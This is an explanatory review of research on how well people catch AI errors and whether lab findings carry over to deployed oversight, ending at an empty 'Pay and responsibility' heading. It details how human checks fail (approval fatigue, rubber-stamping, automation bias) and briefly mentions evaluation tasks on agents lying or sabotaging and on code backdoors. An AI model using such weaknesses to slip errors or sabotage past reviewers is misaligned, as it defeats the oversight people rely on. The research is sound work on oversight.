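# How far lab studies of human verification of AI generalize to deployed oversight

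## What does it mean for a lab finding to hold in deployed oversight?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) often have a person check its work before anyone acts on it, and researchers have run many experiments on how well people do this. In a typical experiment, a paid online participant judges forty AI answers in an hour. A good share of the answers are wrong, the experimenter knows which, and nobody is harmed if the participant misses some. In deployed oversight, the checker might be a software developer who spends the day approving changes proposed by an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision), or a doctor who signs notes drafted by an AI system. Errors are usually rarer there, the checker has other work to do, and a missed mistake ends up in a product or a patient's record. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for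 people, tasks, settings and times other than those studied, which here means how well the participant's results predict the developer's or the doctor's.

Verification is a person's judgement of whether an AI output or proposed action is correct or acceptable. Deployed oversight is verification done during real work, where the decision to accept or reject takes effect. European law relies on this kind of oversight. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, override their output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act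 and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

Companies rely on human checkers even before the law requires them to. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that an overseer's presence does not make oversight reliable. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep approving an agent's prompts stop paying close attention to them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Their framework covers both real-time work, in which a person stops or corrects a single output, and slower work, such as retraining a system whose performance has drifted. Verification is part of the real-time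 work, which is also what most of the experiments study, but *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the tasks in them as mostly artificial and the research as disconnected from practice.

### Acceptance and detection

Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs and 3 of them are wrong. The base rate of errors, which is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them, is 3%. Four hypothetical checkers review the same 100 outputs.

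| Checker | Errors caught (of 3) | Correct outputs rejected (of 97) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Fallible | 2 | 1 | 67% | 1% | 97% |
| Guesser | 0 | 3 | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Rubber stamp | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker catches. The equivalent measure in medical screening is called sensitivity. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly rejects. The acceptance rate is the share of all outputs that the checker approves.

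Three of the four checkers accept exactly 97% of outputs. One of the three is the perfect checker, which accepts 97% because 97% of the outputs are fine. A high acceptance rate therefore proves neither careful nor careless checking. The guesser, which rejects three outputs at random, has the same acceptance rate as the perfect checker but misses all three errors about nine times in ten. The rubber stamp's acceptance rate is only three points higher.

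The relation is simple arithmetic. With b for the base rate, H for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate,

acceptance rate = 1 − bH − (1 − b)F.

A log of approvals gives the number on the left but none of the three on the right. If the base rate of errors is also known, the acceptance rate limits how high the detection rate can be. For example, if 20 of 100 outputs are wrong and the checker accepts 97, the three rejections can include at most 3 of the 20 errors, so the detection rate is at most 15%. A very high approval rate for a coding agent may therefore be alarming or harmless, depending on how often the agent errs.

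### Ability and readiness to object

Detection rates can also mislead, since a checker who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory offers separate measures of how well people distinguish errors from correct outputs and how readily they reject outputs in general. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

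Each output leaves the checker with some impression of how faulty it looks, and the theory treats that impression as a number. Wrong outputs score higher on average than correct ones, but the two sets of scores overlap, because some errors look plausible and some correct answers look odd. The checker objects whenever the score passes a threshold. This threshold is the criterion: how much evidence of a fault the checker needs before objecting. Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is how well the checker tells wrong outputs from right ones, whatever their readiness to object. It equals the distance between the two average scores, in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

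d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z takes a proportion and returns the point on the standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The number c gives the location of the criterion. When c is 0, the checker leans neither way. A positive c means the checker is reluctant to object, and a negative c means the checker objects readily. (Some papers leave out the minus sign, which reverses these meanings.) The fallible checker in the table has a d′ of about 2.7 and a c of about 0.9, which means this person distinguishes right from wrong well and objects sparingly.

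Stanislaw and Todorov give an example with d′ = 2 and c = −0.5, in which the observer detects 93% of targets and raises a false alarm on 31% of non-targets. If the criterion moves to c = 1 and d′ stays the same, the same formulas give a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of about 2%. Someone who looked only at the detection rate would wrongly conclude that the observer had become much less able.

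Criterion changes also happen at work. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items the longer they work, and according to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in their criterion, the amount of evidence they need to call an item faulty. Remedies that act on the criterion would fail if the inspectors had instead become less able to tell faulty items from good ones. Jurors also change their criterion, requiring more evidence to convict when the penalty is severe.

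The two measures separate cleanly only if the scores of wrong and of correct outputs both follow normal curves with the same spread. Testing that assumption requires graded confidence ratings, which an interface with only approve and reject buttons does not collect. Small numbers of errors are a bigger problem. The z of 0 or of 1 is infinite, so the formulas fail for a checker who catches every error or none. One correction adds 0.5 to the counts of caught errors and of false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of wrong and of correct outputs. This gives the rubber stamp in the table, who looked at nothing, a d′ of 1.4. Most researchers would set d′ to 0 in that case, but advocates of the correction recommend it for all data. With only three errors to find, neither choice gives a reliable estimate.

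A person who misses an AI's error might have made the same mistake without the AI. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong AI output that the person would have judged correctly alone. Measuring it requires knowing what people decide without the AI, either by asking them before they see its answer or by running a comparison group that has no AI. Records of ordinary work rarely include either kind of data.

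### Direction, size and level

A finding can carry over in its direction, its size, or the absolute level of performance, and it can easily carry over in some of these ways but not others. For example, a warning label might raise the error detection rate from 50% to 65% in an experiment and from 20% to 26% in a workplace. The direction carries over because the label helps in both places. Whether the size carries over depends on the scale, since the label adds 15 percentage points in the experiment and 6 in the workplace but multiplies detection by 1.3 in both. The level does not carry over, because with the label, participants miss 35% of errors and workers miss 74%.

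Economists have argued over much the same distinction. Levitt and List (2006) model people's choices as depending on how closely others scrutinise them, the context of the decision and how participants come to take part. Lab results may not match ordinary life when any of these differ. They conclude that lab experiments are useful for qualitative insights but poorly suited to estimating the underlying quantities. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, reply that most lab studies aim at general principles of behaviour, so only the direction of an effect has to carry over. Statistical methods now reflect this distinction. According to *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024), Egami and Hartman (2023) provide separate estimators for generalising an effect and for generalising only its sign in *Elements of External Validity*.

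Kessler and Vesterlund's defence covers only part of what people want from research on oversight. It is enough for a designer choosing between two review screens, who only needs to know which is better. A manager deciding whether the better screen is worth an extra minute per case needs to know the size of the gain. A regulator deciding whether human review makes a system safe enough needs to know the level of detection, because safety depends on how many errors still get through. The level is also the least likely of the three to hold outside the lab. An experiment compares groups under the same conditions, so a condition that lowers detection equally in every group doesn't affect the comparison but makes the level unreliable as a forecast.

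### How settings differ

Egami and Hartman sort the ways in which a study can differ from its target into populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. For verification of AI a finer list is more practical:

- the people, including their expertise and their experience with AI
- the task
- the AI system and the kinds of error it makes
- the stakes
- the time available for each item
- the base rate of errors
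- feedback, meaning whether checkers ever learn that a decision was wrong
- duration, which may be one session or several years

Experiments often differ greatly from real work in several of these respects at once. In the studies covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI advice, most participants were novices, and about a third of the studies simulated the AI instead of using a real system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) identifies two more threats to generalization, short artificial tasks and fast-changing AI systems, and recommends treating any single study as informative about one specific configuration.

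The dimensions probably affect different quantities. A change in the base rate of errors changes the acceptance rate even if the checker behaves exactly as before, though rare errors may also change the checker's behaviour. If checkers resemble jurors, higher stakes mainly change how readily they object (the criterion), but the direction is hard to guess because missed errors and needless rejections can both do harm. Expertise seems more likely to improve their ability to tell errors from correct outputs (discriminability). These differences affect which lab results we should expect to hold in deployment. For example, a remedy that works in an experiment by making people readier to object may add little in a job where fear of the consequences already has that effect.

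### What workplace records lack

Measuring checkers at work would avoid the problem of generalizing from the lab, but workplace records usually contain the checker's decision without an independent judgment of whether the output was correct. In an experiment, the researcher knows which outputs are wrong, often because the researcher added the errors to measure detection. These are called seeded errors.

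The gap is widest for cases that nobody flagged. A rejected output tends to get a second look because someone has to fix or replace it, but an accepted one seldom does. The fallible checker from the earlier example rejected three outputs, two of them rightly. If the 97 accepted outputs hide one error, the detection rate is 67%. If they hide eight, it is 20%, and the log is the same in both cases. An employer can have an expert reread a random sample of accepted outputs, but when errors are rare the sample has to be large. If 1% of a large stock of accepted outputs is wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no errors more than a third of the time, and the expert may miss some of the errors it does contain.

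Workplaces also seldom assign people or conditions at random. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* explains that an organisation can't conclude that AI improved performance just because the two are correlated. The people who adopted AI may have been more motivated, or something else may have changed at the same time. Similarly, if reviewers who take longer catch more errors, the extra time may be the cause, or managers may have given suspicious cases, and more time to read them, to their most skilled staff. Random assignment at work would help, but people in the comparison group can secretly use AI, colleagues can influence one another, and the vendor can update the model partway through. Planting known errors in live work would supply the missing correct answers, provided that someone removes any the checker misses before they do harm.

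## What do experiments find when people check AI outputs?

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions that resemble the work of overseeing AI. Depending on the question, raters judged whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was lying, whether an agent was sabotaging its task, or which factual claims were true. The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and earned $15 for a session of about an hour.

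Three raters answered each question without AI help, three more answered it with a kind of help called Top-N, and another three with iterative subtask delegation. The most common answer in each group counted as the human answer. In Top-N, Anthropic's model Sonnet wrote up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each, and the rater chose one. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters would have to weigh the alternatives. In iterative subtask delegation, Google's Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it gave on most of its attempts. The rater could edit those answers and answered the remaining questions.

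### Gains and losses that cancel out

Overall, the help made almost no difference to the accuracy of the human answers, which were right on 62.5% of questions without help, 61.7% with Top-N and 64.5% with subtask delegation. Sonnet alone scored 65.3%.

AI help lowered human accuracy on questions that the models got wrong and raised it on questions they got right. Where Sonnet was wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Top-N. Where Gemini was wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtask delegation. The overall change in accuracy is the sum of the changes on the two groups of questions, each weighted by that group's share of all questions.

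| Help | Model's own answer | Share of questions | Change in human accuracy (points) | Contribution to total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-N | Sonnet right | 65.3% | +7.3 | +4.8 |
| Top-N | Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | −16.1 | −5.6 |
| Subtask delegation | Gemini right | 63.4% | +11.5 | +7.3 |
| Subtask delegation | Gemini wrong | 36.6% | −14.4 | −5.3 |

The contributions add up to −0.8 points for Top-N and +2.0 points for subtask delegation, which are the small overall changes Shi and colleagues report. These totals depend on how often the model errs, and with a more accurate model the same underlying changes would have produced a clear overall gain.

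The 36.7% figure is the share of Sonnet's failures on which three unassisted raters reached the right answer. These raters never saw the model's answer, so the figure is not strictly a detection rate, but this makes the fall to 20.6% a reasonable measure of over-reliance. The measure is rough because the researchers sorted questions by the answer each model gave when working by itself, and the help that raters saw could differ from that answer. On two of the factual datasets, for example, the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping a rater.

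The questions about agents' plans do measure detection. Raters recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with subtask delegation. With help, they also raised fewer false alarms about safe plans. The simplest explanation for both declines is a change in criterion. The raters probably became less ready to object, but may have remained just as able to tell safe plans from unsafe ones.

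Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate on the screen was right, raters who chose one of the candidates picked the right one only 11% of the time on the lie-detection questions, and 16% of the time on questions about which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. Choosing at random among three candidates would have been right more often. Perhaps the wrong answers that a model rates as most plausible also seem most plausible to people, in which case a list of options and reasons does little to help the rater.

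Shi and colleagues call all these comparisons observational because they ran the three conditions as separate Prolific studies and cannot establish from their records that participants were randomly assigned. Only 11 people made all the unassisted judgements of the agents' plans, compared with 21 using Top-N and 43 using subtask delegation, so a few careful raters could account for much of the high unassisted detection rate. On one dataset, the researchers' software initially discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but only 0.08% of the answers from raters with subtask delegation. This problem created most of subtask delegation's apparent advantage on that dataset until the researchers fixed it.

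The questions are also unusually hard for AI. The researchers wanted tasks on which people and models both make mistakes, so they required a screening model to score below 70%. They excluded datasets most often because the model did too well. For example, it scored 95.8% on a test of finding backdoors hidden in code. The rule makes sense for a study of how people correct models, but it leaves an error rate of about 35% and removes the kinds of task that organisations are probably most willing to hand over to AI.

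### Confidence and effort

If checkers knew when they were likely to be wrong, an organisation could send only their doubtful cases to someone else. The 416 raters gave a confidence rating with every answer, and Shi and colleagues tested whether such signals could be used to choose between the human answer and the model's. Choosing correctly every time either the unassisted raters or Sonnet had the right answer would have scored 78.0%, more than ten points above either source alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and type of help. Even with the best-performing rule for each, the score averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source.

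The confidence signals were too weak to identify the errors. A common measure of a confidence signal is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless signal and 1 for a perfect one. Agreement among the three human raters scored 0.64. The models' stated confidence did somewhat better, at 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Raters with subtask delegation also reported higher confidence than unassisted raters, even though they were right less often in cases where Gemini was wrong.

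Overconfidence can also make people use AI too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) describes an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own judgement. Yet they put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, which is when a wrong prediction would be hardest to notice.

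The physicians in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) also trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct ones. Both problems were worse with a model that reasoned without using tools. A remedy that only makes people more sceptical would lead them to trust fewer incorrect outputs but distrust more correct ones.

### Doctors who had training in AI

Trained professionals might resist bad advice better than online raters, who have little reason to know much about the questions they judge. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six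 written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. The recommendations were unaltered for half the doctors, chosen at random. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the answers, including the evidence given for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and doctors whose advice contained errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group whose advice contained errors.

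The second group's averages include three cases with no planted error, so they understate the effect of an error. If these doctors did as well as the others on those three cases, they named the right diagnosis only about 62% of the time on the three cases with errors. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on a doctor who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger still.

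It is harder to say how much of this shortfall comes from over-reliance, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI. Some of the shortfall may come from cases that the doctors would also have got wrong alone, but that good advice would have helped them get right. Evidence on how much AI helps doctors is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, and a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI did improve diagnosis. It also describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, so the loss of good advice is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

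The trial is nonetheless stronger evidence than the rater study that wrong outputs cause mistakes, because the researchers randomly assigned who received them. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not eliminate the problem, but not whether it reduced it. The researchers also created the errors themselves, and these may be easier or harder to spot than errors a model makes on its own.

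### The same mark with two labels

Wrong advice from a colleague can mislead people too. To isolate the effect of the AI label, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise already marked 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. They randomly assigned both the label and whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient. The fair mark was 8 in the harsh version, where four of the five answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was correct.

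Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away. When the mark they were shown was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.38 points away on average if they thought it came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from AI. That difference of 0.20 points is about 14% of the distance under the human label. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark they were shown was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

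The AI label made teachers correct less, but only when the error was harsh. This effect was modest compared with a larger problem, which was that teachers corrected too little even when they thought the error was human. The exercise came with a list that marked every answer as correct or incorrect, so teachers could find the fair mark just by counting. Yet when they believed a colleague had made the harsh error, their final marks were still almost half as far from the fair mark as the original mark was. Much of what looks like automation bias in other experiments may be a general reluctance to move far from any existing mark or answer. Separating the two requires a comparison in which the output is labelled as human.

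Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to how competent the teachers thought the grader was. This explanation is less certain than the effect itself. The teachers answered the questions about competence after giving their marks, and in both versions they rated human graders as more able than the algorithm. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between some of these groups may be due to chance.

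Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so the experiment could not measure a false alarm rate. But all the teachers had the list of correct answers, so a difference in ability is an unlikely explanation. The label more probably changed how readily they overruled the mark. The list also made the task easier than real grading, and Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, fatigue and time pressure could increase reliance on the AI or prompt more independent judgement. Nothing was at stake for a student, and the teachers' only reward was a donation of €0.50 to charity for each completed survey.

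### Law students reviewing debt cases

In some experiments, reviewers catch most of the AI's mistakes and do better overall with its help. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, tested an assistant for reviewing default judgments, which American courts struggle to do well. A court can issue a default judgment when the defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, and in Los Angeles debt collection cases only 6% of defendants respond. Staff attorneys then have about four minutes per case to check over a dozen legal requirements, such as whether the debt is too old to collect.

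The assistant, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, searches the case file, recommends whether each requirement is satisfied and quotes the relevant passages, each of which the reviewer can open on its original page. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. After 80 minutes of training that a court attorney had helped design, the students read real case files averaging about 55 pages. The task was artificial in other ways. The students' decisions affected nobody, and each student reviewed only 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case and an explicit checklist that the court does not normally use.

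With the assistant, average accuracy on each requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by 26%. The assistant's recommendations were right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the requirement. The students caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students had judged correctly. They gained more accuracy by following correct recommendations than they lost by following these wrong ones. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though these differences may be due to chance.

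Unassisted students rejected 73% of the cases with defects serious enough to block a judgment and 18% of the sound cases. Students with the assistant rejected 82% and 9%. Discriminability (d′) rose from about 1.5 to about 2.3 with the assistant, and the criterion was almost unchanged. This suggests that the assistant made students better at telling defective cases from sound ones without making them stricter. But the detection rates rest on only 11 defective cases, of which the unassisted students caught 8 and the assisted students 9. The drop in rejections of sound cases is much better established.

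The good result is probably due in part to how quickly the students could check the assistant's answers. Finding the date of a last payment in 55 pages is slow, but checking a date that the assistant has quoted takes seconds. Worledge and colleagues found significant time savings on most requirements that involve searching through evidence. The raters with Top-N had only the model's candidate answers and reasons, which aren't enough to show which answer is true. Assistants that point to evidence may therefore cause less over-reliance than assistants that only argue for a conclusion, although no experiment described here varied only this feature.

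The researchers also audited the court's decisions. In a random sample of more than 90 requests for default judgment, six had defects that should have blocked the judgment, but the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers studied. Even the students without AI did far better, presumably because they had a checklist and more time, so the students' detection rates are a poor predictor of the court's. The assistant's benefit could also differ at the court. With four minutes per case, unassisted staff would probably miss more defects than the students did, so an assistant could help more, but assisted staff would also have less time to open the quotations. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court.

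### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Before most of these studies appeared, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported results as Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

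When people had to choose among fixed options, as they do when they approve or reject an output, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people had to create something, the estimate was positive (0.19), though not clearly different from zero. Whether people or the AI were better at the task alone mattered even more than the type of task. Combinations did better than people alone when people were better than the AI (0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

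Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When it was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, human checking adds least on tasks where the AI is more accurate than the people checking it, and these are a growing share of tasks.

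Most of the AI systems in that analysis were not generative, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. For a much larger update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to search the literature on generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and in these, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone or the AI alone (−0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). Some individual studies have still found the opposite, such as *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), in which people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone.

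The update also found that crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. The 2024 analysis had found no significant difference by type of participant. If the newer result holds, experiments with crowdworkers may underestimate how much AI helps employees. But crowdworkers may also get different tasks and AI systems, and the analysis can't separate the effects of these differences.

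Neither analysis measures how often people detect AI errors. An overall score can fall because people accept the AI's errors or because they overrule its correct outputs, and an oversight programme would respond to these problems in opposite ways. The averages also combine results from very different tasks. Among the 416 raters, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but Top-N lowered it by 26.3 points on factual questions that call for a web search.

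Results also vary within medicine, partly because researchers count differently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases, and time pressure did not change that rate. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those, pathologists made a diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's error. That is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. The first percentage measures how much harm the AI's errors did in the trial, and the second measures how often pathologists failed to catch an error.

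### Findings to compare with real work

The experiments support four findings with different degrees of certainty:

- People accept some wrong AI outputs that they would have judged correctly alone, and expertise or training in AI does not fully prevent this.
- A small average effect of AI help can combine a gain where the AI is right with a loss where it is wrong.
- Checkers' confidence, and their agreement with one another, are weak signs of whether they have caught an error.
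- The effect of AI help differs greatly between tasks, in direction as well as size.

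## How do people, stakes, pay and time differ between experiments and work?

Few participants in these studies were trained staff with a reputation to protect and a queue of work to clear, and almost half of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. These differences between participants and staff are a problem only if they change how people check AI outputs. They could affect how fast people work, how much they rely on the AI or how many of its errors they detect, and often one of these changes without the others.

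### Crowdworkers, staff and specialists

Few studies compare staff with untrained people on the staff's own task, but *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) does so for face recognition. When someone applies for an Australian passport, software searches existing passport photographs for similar faces, and an officer checks whether any of them shows the applicant under another name. In the study, 24 passport officers who do this daily, 7 specialist facial examiners, and 48 students and members of the public did a version of this task. Each photograph came with eight candidates, and in half the trials one of them showed the same person.

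The officers were right in 48.1% of trials and the untrained group in 47.6%. The two groups' criteria were also about the same, so the job had made the officers neither more accurate nor more suspicious. Length of service, which ranged from two months to 26 years, had no detectable relation to accuracy. Earlier, *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had also found officers no better than students. When those officers compared photos with the person in front of them, they accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos.

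The specialist examiners did much better, at 69.1%. They chose the wrong face less often than the other groups, but they were just as likely to say the person was absent when one of the candidates was a match. The study had only seven examiners and no record of how good they were before they took the job, so it can't separate the effects of training, feedback from colleagues and natural talent.

Students' accuracy would therefore have been a good guide to that of ordinary officers but not of specialists. Feedback may be part of the reason. White and colleagues cite experiments in which telling people whether they were right improved their face matching, but an officer who approves a fraudulent application presumably seldom finds out. Developers often do find out when a change they approved breaks a product. Experience probably improves detection more in jobs that reveal mistakes, so novices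 may be worse stand-ins for developers than for passport officers.

Individual staff differed from one another far more than officers as a group differed from students. In the 2015 study, passport staff's accuracy ranged from 20% to 85%. The ordinary officers' scores had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, so the average of a randomly chosen team of four would typically differ from the average for all officers by about 8 points. Even an experiment that measures the overall average perfectly can therefore predict a small team's accuracy poorly.

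Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (2026) studied this spread on a larger scale in *The influence of face recognition ability and race*. Nearly 4,000 people took a standard face-recognition test, and high scorers were much more likely to see similarities between faces as the algorithms did, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). Dobolyi concludes that an organisation needs to measure each reviewer's ability, as it would an AI model's. But the study measured agreement with algorithms rather than detection of their errors. If the best reviewers see faces as the algorithms do, they may also share some of the algorithms' mistakes, which would make them less useful as a check than their scores suggest.

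People's performance still varies when they have AI advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, ran three face-matching experiments with an AI that was right about 93% of the time. Participants often failed to dismiss its wrong predictions, and on average they did no better with its help than the AI did alone, though some individuals did better.

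### Tasks and systems

Researchers often simplify the task as well. They may ask people to predict what an AI will decide, or to rate how much they trust it, instead of asking them to make a decision with its help. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether these substitutes produce the same results as a decision task.

The experiments used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. Its explanations were either pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one online experiment, 183 people did the proxy task of predicting the AI's decision after seeing the true fat content. In another, 102 people made their own decisions about the fat content, most of them with the AI's recommendations and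 explanations.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI when predicting its decisions (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the AI when making one's own decisions (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Own decisions correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Own decisions correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted it more when it showed similar meals, while people who made their own decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They argue that the proxy task of predicting the AI's decisions forces people to study its reasoning, which they might otherwise ignore.

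Even in the decision task, trust ratings were a poor guide to whether people caught the AI's errors. People trusted the AI more with ingredient lists, but the lists left them 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. A designer who picked the explanation users trusted more would have let more errors through. The choice of task also changed the direction of an effect on trust. Both tasks were short online exercises about food, so the experiments don't show how well even the decision task predicts behaviour at work.

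In *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research* (Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues, 2025), ten dental specialists described how an experiment differed from their usual work. They had diagnosed mouth lesions from photographs, with help from an AI that classified each lesion as cancerous, an ulcer or an injury. "We don't actually work this way," one senior clinician said. In practice, the clinician would see the patient and consider age, smoking and whether the patient wore braces. Participants also said they would use such a tool mainly for complex or ambiguous cases, whereas the experiment had them consult it for one case after another.

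The pace of experiments might itself create over-reliance. Turchi and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues suggesting that uninterrupted series of decisions encourage complacency. A dentist who turns to the AI only when puzzled might examine its answer more closely, or accept it more readily because the case is hard. The interviews show that working patterns differ, but not how the difference affects detection. Effects on reliance can also be hard to predict. In the dental experiment, revealing the AI's information in stages slightly increased how far participants moved towards its advice, although the researchers had hoped it would reduce over-reliance. With ten participants, that increase could easily be chance.

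The AI system may also be simulated, as it was in about a third of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Simulation lets researchers decide exactly when the AI errs, as Buçinca and colleagues did, but the review warns that people may behave differently with an unrealistic system. This is plausible, but the review doesn't estimate the effect on reliance or error detection.

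There is better evidence that what people hear about a system matters. In one experiment, Kokje and colleagues described the same AI as 95% accurate, described it as 70% accurate or gave no figure. Its advice improved participants' accuracy most when they were given no figure. Employees usually hear something about a tool from its vendor, their managers or their colleagues, and few experiments reproduce this.

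Even similar experiments can produce opposite results. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 crowdworkers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Participants first answered without the AI, then saw its advice and gave a final answer. Highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction made people less likely to accept correct advice. Schemmer and colleagues had found the opposite with a similar interface and similar participants. Such differences are often hard to explain without the underlying data, and Collins (2025) reports in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* that fewer than 10% of the papers Collins had read in this field had openly available data.

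### Pay and responsibility

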